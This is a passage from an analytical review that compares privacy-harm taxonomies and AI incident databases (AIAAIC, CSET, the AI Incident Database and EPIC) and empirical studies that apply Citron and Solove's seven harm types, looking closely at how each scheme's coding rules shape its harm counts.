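Lee and colleagues then coded the reports, which means they read each one and assigned it to categories by written rules. They started with Solove's 16 activities and revised the list as they read. They folded appropriation (using someone's identity for one's own ends) into distortion, because the two always occurred together in their cases. They also dropped interrogation, blackmail, breach of confidentiality and decisional interference. That left 11 activities, to which they added a twelfth category, phrenology or physiognomy, for systems that infer someone's character, emotions or social traits from their body, face or voice. Their example is a model purported to tell from photographs whether people were gay.

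The new category, physiognomy, fills a gap in the 2006 taxonomy. The nearest existing entry is aggregation, which means combining pieces of information to learn something that none of them reveals alone. Aggregation doesn't cover a model that infers a person's traits from a single photograph, because nothing is being combined. But like the categories taken from Solove, physiognomy is a type of privacy problem, not a type of harm.

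The researchers also judged what AI had contributed to each case. They said that AI created a risk if it fundamentally enabled it, as with deepfake pornography, and exacerbated a risk if it increased the scale or intensity of one that would have existed anyway. Surveillance was the most common risk, with 150 cases, followed by identification, with 124. AI usually exacerbated surveillance risks but never created them. AI created or exacerbated the risk in 298 of the 321 cases, or 92.8 percent.

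The category labels are better supported than the 92.8 percent figure. After training on 132 cases, two coders independently labeled 65 more, and their agreement averaged 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They decided what AI had contributed by discussing each case together, so there is no comparable score for the 92.8 percent figure.

Coding by problem also leaves out what happened to the victim. In one case, an artist with a rare medical condition found private medical photographs of herself in a dataset used to train image generators. Lee and colleagues code this as exclusion, meaning she had no notice of the use or control over it. In the seven-type typology it would be an autonomy harm, and possibly a psychological one, depending on how the discovery affected her.

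These figures cover cases only up to August 2023. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analyzes 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the same repository. It defines a privacy incident as one that creates or amplifies any of Lee and colleagues' 12 risks, so Solove's 2006 taxonomy still determines which privacy cases it includes. Its codes are new and cover the type of incident, its cause, who was responsible, who disclosed it and what followed. It sorts consequences into four groups that range from harm to individuals to effects on society, and does not use the seven types.

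The most common type of incident in the newer sample was fake content, including impersonation and sexual images made without consent. In Lee and colleagues' sample, it was surveillance. The two studies use different categories, so the comparison is rough, but the change fits the spread of image and voice generators in those years. The newer sample is also incomplete. The researchers checked 20 reports that had neither a privacy nor an ethics label, and 12 met their definitions.

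### AIAAIC and CSET

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, present a new scheme for the AIAAIC repository, which by then held more than 1,500 incidents and issues. More than 25 volunteers worked on it and tested drafts by coding 39 incidents over nine rounds. It has nine harm types, divided into 69 specific harms:

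- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

The first four have the same names as types in Citron and Solove's typology, and the fifth is close to economic harm. Abercrombie and colleagues do not cite Citron and Solove's article, but they do cite EPIC's 2023 report, and their chart comparing taxonomies credits EPIC with covering seven of their nine types. AIAAIC could have picked up ideas from the article through EPIC, but Abercrombie and colleagues do not say that they took any category from EPIC.

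The contents of the categories also suggest that AIAAIC's taxonomy was not borrowed directly from Citron and Solove. Its autonomy type includes impersonation and loss of copyright. AIAAIC classes manipulation and coercion, which Citron and Solove treat as autonomy harms, as psychological harms, and it classes chilling effects as societal harms. It lists discrimination and loss of privacy as specific harms under human rights. Adding up "autonomy harms" from EPIC and AIAAIC would therefore combine different kinds of harm. Abercrombie and colleagues describe the list as a first version and expect to revise it.

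CSET's scheme looks less like the typology. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) developed it after a year spent coding about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection. The notes in their paper, *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, do not cite Citron and Solove. The scheme divides all harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as an injury, a financial loss or a damaged car, is material, so an outsider can observe and verify it. Intangible harm cannot be observed directly, although its effects sometimes can. Each group has suggested categories, and users may add their own.

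Hoffmann and Frase adapted the framework for the AI Incident Database, keeping only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms. They left out privacy violations and psychological harm, although they recognized both as relevant. They chose kinds of harm that appeared often, interested policymakers and were fairly easy to assess from news reports.

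MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has since expanded CSET's scheme. It rates incidents in the same database on 13 categories of harm, ten of them based on CSET's, and adds psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. A language model assigns each incident one of five severity levels in each category. The lowest level, "negligible", includes cases where nobody reported that kind of harm, so a low score for psychological harm may mean only that a journalist did not ask about it. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* for 2026 shows three schemes in use, including CSET's but not Citron and Solove's.

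### What gets into a court and what gets into a database

A federal court decides whether an injury is concrete before it hears the rest of the case. Incident databases don't award damages, so they can include harms that would fail this test. AIAAIC's coders mark a harm as "actual" if the sources explicitly state that it occurred and as "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. Under that rule, a coder could record potential reputational harm to the 6,332 people who lacked standing in *TransUnion*.

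Hoffmann and Frase draw a similar line between harm events, which happened, and harm issues, which reasonably could have. They add near misses for tangible harm in the AI Incident Database. They imagine a self-driving car that fails to recognize a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, and if the intersection is empty, the failure is still a harm issue worth recording. In the *TransUnion* majority's driving example, a near miss gave nobody a claim. The rules differ because engineers can learn what to fix from a near miss, while a court has no loss to compensate.

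CSET is less strict than a court about who was harmed, at least for intangible harm. It accepts intangible harm to a describable group, whereas tangible harm must affect a specific, identifiable entity. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of Google's advertising system, which showed ads for criminal-record checks more often on searches for names associated with Black people. A coder can record this harm without finding any one person the ads hurt, but a plaintiff would have to show that she herself was injured.

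However, CSET counts a harm only if it would not have occurred had the AI system been absent or behaved differently, and the version for the AI Incident Database excludes software that only follows fixed rules. Hoffmann and Frase therefore exclude a kidney-function formula that underestimated the risk to Black patients for decades. TransUnion's name-matching add-on would probably be excluded for the same reason, even though 1,853 people won claims over it.

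EPIC's California table does not indicate whether each harm happened. The entry on a man who drove a Tesla at a wall painted to look like a road, as a test, is labeled "physical" and "economic". An entry on Autopilot that cites dozens of deaths has the same labels. The Workday entry rests on a plaintiff's allegation, and another describes automated tenant screening as "likely" to lead to discrimination. This is acceptable in a list meant to illustrate dangers, but readers cannot use the table to count harms that occurred.

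CSET separates tangible harm from intangible harm to get more consistent data. Its coders agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, an automated camera at a Scottish soccer match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. People would disagree about whether this was an inconvenience for the fans or caused the fans or the referee emotional distress. If several databases define deaths and financial losses the same way, researchers can combine their figures without first settling such disagreements.

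Tangible harm covers only roughly two of the seven types, physical and economic. The other five (reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms) are intangible, though they may lead to a tangible loss later. An analyst who relied only on the tangible figures would therefore favor visible losses, as Citron and Solove criticize judges for doing. CSET does not require this, since it has a separate category for intangible harm. But its version for the AI Incident Database left out privacy and psychological harm, and so omitted much of what the typology was meant to capture.

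It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from intangibility. Hoffmann and Frase describe the pattern without giving agreement scores. Lee and colleagues reached very high agreement on categories such as surveillance and exposure, which are no more tangible than distress. Their two coders had trained together on the same cases, which helps agreement. They were also coding what a system did, which a news report usually describes, whereas a report may not mention distress.

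### One incident under four schemes

Hoffmann and Frase describe a case that shows how the schemes differ in practice. Reporters revealed in 2018 that the Dutch Tax Authority was using software to predict which families receiving childcare benefits were likely to commit fraud. The software wrongly flagged thousands of families for fraud. The authority stopped their payments, and thousands fell into debt. The software disproportionately flagged immigrant families because it treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk.

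The CSET row below is Hoffmann and Frase's own coding. The other rows apply each scheme's definitions to the same reported facts.

| Scheme | Labels | Reported facts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-type typology | economic; discrimination | lost benefits and debt; more accusations against immigrant families |
| 2006 taxonomy | aggregation | prediction of fraud from personal data |
| AIAAIC | financial loss, benefits loss and discrimination, all "actual" | as for the seven types |
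| CSET | tangible: financial loss; intangible: differential treatment | as for the seven types |

The three harm schemes agree on substance, but AIAAIC records the stopped payments twice, once as a financial loss and once, under human rights, as a loss of entitlements. A count of harms by type would therefore make the case look worse under AIAAIC than under CSET, even though the facts are the same.

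The 2006 taxonomy does not cover the debt or the discrimination. The aggregation label is also a judgment, based on Lee and colleagues, who put systems that predict crime from personal records in that category. But only this row describes a privacy problem. The economic and discrimination labels alone would apply equally to a biased official using a paper file.

None of the rows includes psychological or reputational harm. Families whom the state falsely accuses of fraud very probably suffer both, but Hoffmann and Frase report only the financial harm and the unequal treatment in their short account. A fuller account might well support more labels, so the labels assigned under any of these schemes depend partly on how much the reporter wrote down.

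## How well the types fit real incidents

Two research teams have applied the seven types to hundreds of real incidents. One team collected incidents from news articles, and the other asked people to describe their own. Both studied digital privacy in general, so only some of the incidents involve AI.

### Incidents in the news

For *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms*, Shannon Veitch and colleagues searched six American, British and Australian news outlets for articles from 2024 that mentioned privacy or surveillance. They kept 178 articles, which described 257 incidents. They left out data breaches and software bugs because they wanted cases in which the technology had worked as intended. They divided the incidents into 341 "privacy-based attacks", each of which follows one flow of data from a person to whoever used it to cause a harm. Both a stalker with a GPS tracker and an insurer that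 raises a driver's premium because of data from a driving app count as attackers.

Veitch and colleagues used six of the seven types. They dropped relationship harm because, in their sample, psychological or reputational harm already covered it. But a relationship can lose its confidentiality and trust without anyone suffering distress or disgrace, and dropping the type leaves out that harm. Their sample includes patients who were deterred from seeking healthcare by privacy problems. They coded these cases as autonomy harms, but the cases also seem to involve damage to the patients' trust in their doctors.

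The team also added categories for explicit images made or shared without consent and for mass surveillance. Normally an article had to state the harm, but the researchers made exceptions for these two practices and for targeted advertising, because reporters seldom spell out the harms they cause. For the images, they relied on earlier research that had found psychological and social harm. They argued that mass surveillance makes people hold back from things they would otherwise do, an effect that is hard to observe. They classified targeted advertising under autonomy.

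The two added categories, explicit imagery and mass surveillance, are causes of harm. The codebook defines the first as the creation or spread of explicit images, and the second as systematic attention to people's lives, across a city or more, that aims to influence them. Both belong with the activities in Solove's 2006 taxonomy, which already includes surveillance and exposure. The typology already covers the resulting harms as emotional distress, damaged reputation and chilling effects. Listing the acts separately makes some sense in a study of prevention, because an engineer can block an act more easily than the feeling it causes. But it also changes the totals. Autonomy received 56 labels, 37 of them for targeted advertising. If the researchers had also counted mass surveillance under autonomy, the total could have been 82.

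The coding rules had an even larger effect on the count for discrimination. Nine attacks received that label, because the researchers applied it only when an article mentioned discrimination directly. Explicit imagery received 108 labels under the opposite rule, which presumed harm even if the article described none. Veitch and colleagues say that nine is probably too low, and cite a study that found most "nudification" platforms explicitly targeted women. Presuming discrimination in every explicit-imagery attack could have raised the count to as many as 117. That would be too high, since not every such attack singles out women, but a reader who saw only the totals couldn't tell how much they depended on the rule.

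The study's clearest finding about AI also concerns nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The researchers rated attacks with explicit imagery as typically "low power", meaning that an average person has the resources to carry them out. Most of the discrimination attacks required the resources of a government or a large company, and several involved AI, including facial recognition, software for managing workers, and fraud detection.

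AI also contributed to other types of harm. When police charged people on the basis of facial-recognition matches, the researchers coded the harm as reputational. In another incident, YouTube caused economic harm by training AI services on creators' content, which hurt the creators' job prospects. Both cases fit the typology, although reputational harm is an awkward category for prosecution because a defendant may also lose money and freedom.

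### Incidents people describe themselves

Kirsten Chapman and colleagues ran the other study, *Beyond the Legal Lens*. In January 2025 they asked American participants whether they had experienced each of the 16 activities in the 2006 taxonomy. Each participant then described up to three of those experiences, chosen at random. After removing hypothetical answers, the researchers coded the remaining 369 reports from 151 people with the seven types. They also recorded who was responsible, the motive and the kind of information, but had no separate code for AI.

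The table compares the two studies. An attack or report can have several labels, so the columns add up to more than the number of cases.

| Type of harm | Veitch and colleagues: labels on 341 attacks | Chapman and colleagues: share of 369 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 135 | 17% (64) |
| Autonomy | 56 | 37% (138) |
| Economic | 33 | 0.5% (2) |
| Reputational | 31 | 11% (42) |
| Physical | 28 | 0.3% (1) |
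| Discrimination | 9 | 0.3% (1) |
| Relationship | merged into other types | 3% (12) |
| Added categories | explicit imagery 108; mass surveillance 26 | loss of psychological safety 50% (185) |

Much of the difference comes from how the incidents were collected. Newspapers report arrests, assaults and lost jobs, while the survey participants often described targeted advertising, data breaches and embarrassing posts. Definitions also explain some of the difference, because ten of the 28 physical harms in the news sample were arrests, which fall outside Citron and Solove's definition of physical harm.

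Half of the survey reports fell into a new category, loss of psychological safety. It includes fear of a future loss (73 reports), lasting paranoia about technology (69), a general feeling of being unsafe (38) and "missing out" (36). Chapman and colleagues conclude that most of the harms people reported were not tangible. They contrast this with the typology, which they say places more emphasis on provable or tangible harms.

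That description fits the courts better than it fits Citron and Solove, who want judges to recognize intangible harm. The appendix to the survey study reproduces their definition of emotional distress, which includes fear and "various degrees of anxiety". Psychological harm therefore already covered most of the new category. If the two were combined, psychological harm would appear in between 50 and 67 percent of the reports, depending on how many have both labels.

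The new category, fear of future harm, is still useful. Fear of economic harm appeared in 8.9 percent of reports, compared with 0.5 percent for economic harm, and fear of physical harm appeared in 5.7 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for physical harm. After several data breaches, one participant changed their Social Security number and phone number and moved house because they feared what might happen. A single category for emotional distress would group this person with someone who was briefly annoyed. The separate category would also be useful after *TransUnion*, because a plaintiff who is only at risk of harm may have to rely on distress.

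"Missing out" is a less coherent category. It covers both the feeling of being exploited and the time people spent repairing the damage, for example by freezing their credit files. Citron and Solove discuss lost time under economic harm. About 19 reports mentioned time and effort, so reclassifying them as economic harm could raise that count from two to about 21.

Some of the fears also had no privacy violation behind them. In 13.3 percent of reports, people felt they were under surveillance, and many believed their phones were listening to their conversations. Chapman and colleagues think these people are probably wrong about how the surveillance works, but count the feeling as legitimate. Another participant received an extortion email about compromising photographs that they knew did not exist, and still felt uneasy. Real tracking may well explain the feeling of being under surveillance,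 but it's harder to find a privacy violation in the email case, and Citron and Solove's scheme requires one.

The survey's wording probably also increased the share of intangible harms. Half of the 16 screening questions were about something that had made the participant feel uncomfortable, and none were about injury or lost money. The follow-up question was how the incident had caused "discomfort or harm". People answering such questions will mostly describe feelings, so the survey is better evidence that intangible harms exist than of how common they are.

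### Emotional labor, gig work and organizations

Smaller studies have tested the typology in particular settings. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 American workers about software said to infer people's feelings from sources such as their faces, voices or messages. Six knew their employers had used it on them, and the other nine imagined it being added to monitoring they already faced. The researchers used the seven types as a guide and noted that Citron and Solove had not developed them specifically for AI.

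Their main addition is emotional labor, the work of showing the feelings an employer expects, such as smiling while sad. Emotion AI can enforce this work by checking whether people comply. Workers may also fake a feeling to hide their real one from the software. In a poster, Roemmich and colleagues list these burdens alongside psychological, reputational, autonomy and relationship harms, and note that they differ by gender and race. A summary from the University of Michigan School of Information adds economic, physical and discrimination harms, so the two sources together cover all seven types.

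According to Chapman and colleagues, Cassidy Pyle and colleagues (2024) found that job seekers face a similar pressure to display certain emotions. Chapman and colleagues count emotional labor as missing from the typology, but much of it fits. The pressure to smile is a form of coercion, the strain is emotional distress, and an unequal burden on women or minorities is discrimination. The effort itself has no obvious label, though, and an employer could demand a lot of it before anyone became distressed.

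Veronica Rivera and colleagues (2024) raised a different problem in research on gig workers. As Chapman and colleagues summarize it, Citron and Solove tie autonomy to informed decisions about data, whereas the gig workers described harms to their autonomy over their own bodies. The criticism is fair for three of the six autonomy subtypes (failure to inform, thwarted expectations and lack of control), which all concern personal data. It is less fair for coercion, which isn't limited to data. Veitch and colleagues coded domestic abuse and control over a person's location as autonomy harms.

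The typology also mainly covers harms to people. According to Chapman and colleagues, Jayati Dev and colleagues (2023) found that all the types applied to individuals but only physical, economic and reputational harm applied to organizations. Even physical harm fits organizations poorly, because a company has no body. This limit matters when the victim of an AI incident is a business, such as a firm that loses money to a deepfake of its chief executive.

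### A separate list of 14 concerns

*What's Privacy Good for?* (Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan, 2025) also defines privacy by the harms it prevents, but it uses its own list of 14, which draws little on the typology. The paper cites Solove's 2006 taxonomy but not Citron and Solove's article, and five of its 14 definitions cite AIAAIC's taxonomy. Its theory comes from research on procedural justice, which concerns whether the people affected by a decision find the process fair.

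Gajavalli and colleagues asked 400 students how strongly they agreed that AI would cause each of the 14 harms if it inferred personal data to predict who would drop out of a course or whom to hire. Answers about the different harms were closely correlated. For the dropout question, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was at least 0.93 for every kind of data. The researchers conclude that the list reliably measures one thing, privacy harm. This result supports using the list to produce an overall score. It is weaker support for using the list as a classification, because it gives little evidence that people distinguish one harm from another.

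They then tried the list on 36 education and employment incidents from the AI Incident Database and found at least one matching concern for 35. The remaining incident had too little information. The test is easy to pass because the list includes "invasion of privacy" and "violation of ethics", which would cover many incidents on their own. One author assigned the labels and another reviewed them. The published breakdown names only about 20 of the 35 incidents.

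Several of the 14 concerns, such as inaccuracy, inconsistency and unreliability, describe faults in a decision rather than its effects on people. None of them covers economic or physical harm. When Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused people of fraud, the researchers labeled the case as unfairness, inaccuracy and stress. Citron and Solove's seven types would cover any benefits these people lost but, unlike the 14 concerns, have no label for the system's error.

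The same word can mean different things in the two lists. Gajavalli and colleagues applied "manipulation" to students at Carmel High School using a fake racist video to deceive others. In Citron and Solove's typology, manipulation means improperly influencing a person's choices. The harm to the person in the video would more naturally count as reputational.

### Overlap, agreement and severity

The types overlap in practice. Veitch and colleagues define an attack as leading to one harm, yet their 341 attacks have 426 labels. In the survey, the 138 reports of autonomy harm have 253 subtype labels, an average of nearly two each. A single act can fit several subtypes. For example, a company that secretly sells data may fail to inform its customers, break a promise to them and take away their control. The subtypes therefore add detail but don't sort the cases into separate groups.

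Neither team reports how often its coders agreed on the harms before discussing them. In the survey study, two researchers coded the answers separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. Veitch and colleagues coded in two teams, settled doubtful cases as a group and had a pair of researchers review everything. They argue that agreement scores do not suit their method because its purpose is to reach a shared understanding of the codes. This argument is reasonable for developing categories, but without the scores, readers cannot tell whether another team would have reached similar totals.

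The news study does report agreement on which articles to include, between 92 and 99 percent depending on the outlet. These figures are less impressive than they look because most articles were rejected. The search of the *New York Times* returned 1,858 articles, and only 84 passed the first full round of checks, so rejecting every article would have matched more than 95 percent of those decisions.

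Neither study measures how severe a harm was. In the survey, a friend's unflattering birthday photograph and a leaked nude each count as one report. In the news sample, a young person's suicide after sexual extortion counts as one physical harm, as does an arrest. Veitch and colleagues warn readers not to treat their counts as rates of harm in general. They do rate the resources an attacker needs, but these ratings don't reliably indicate severity. Some of the worst harms in their sample came from individuals with very few resources, while targeted advertising generally required a company with far more.
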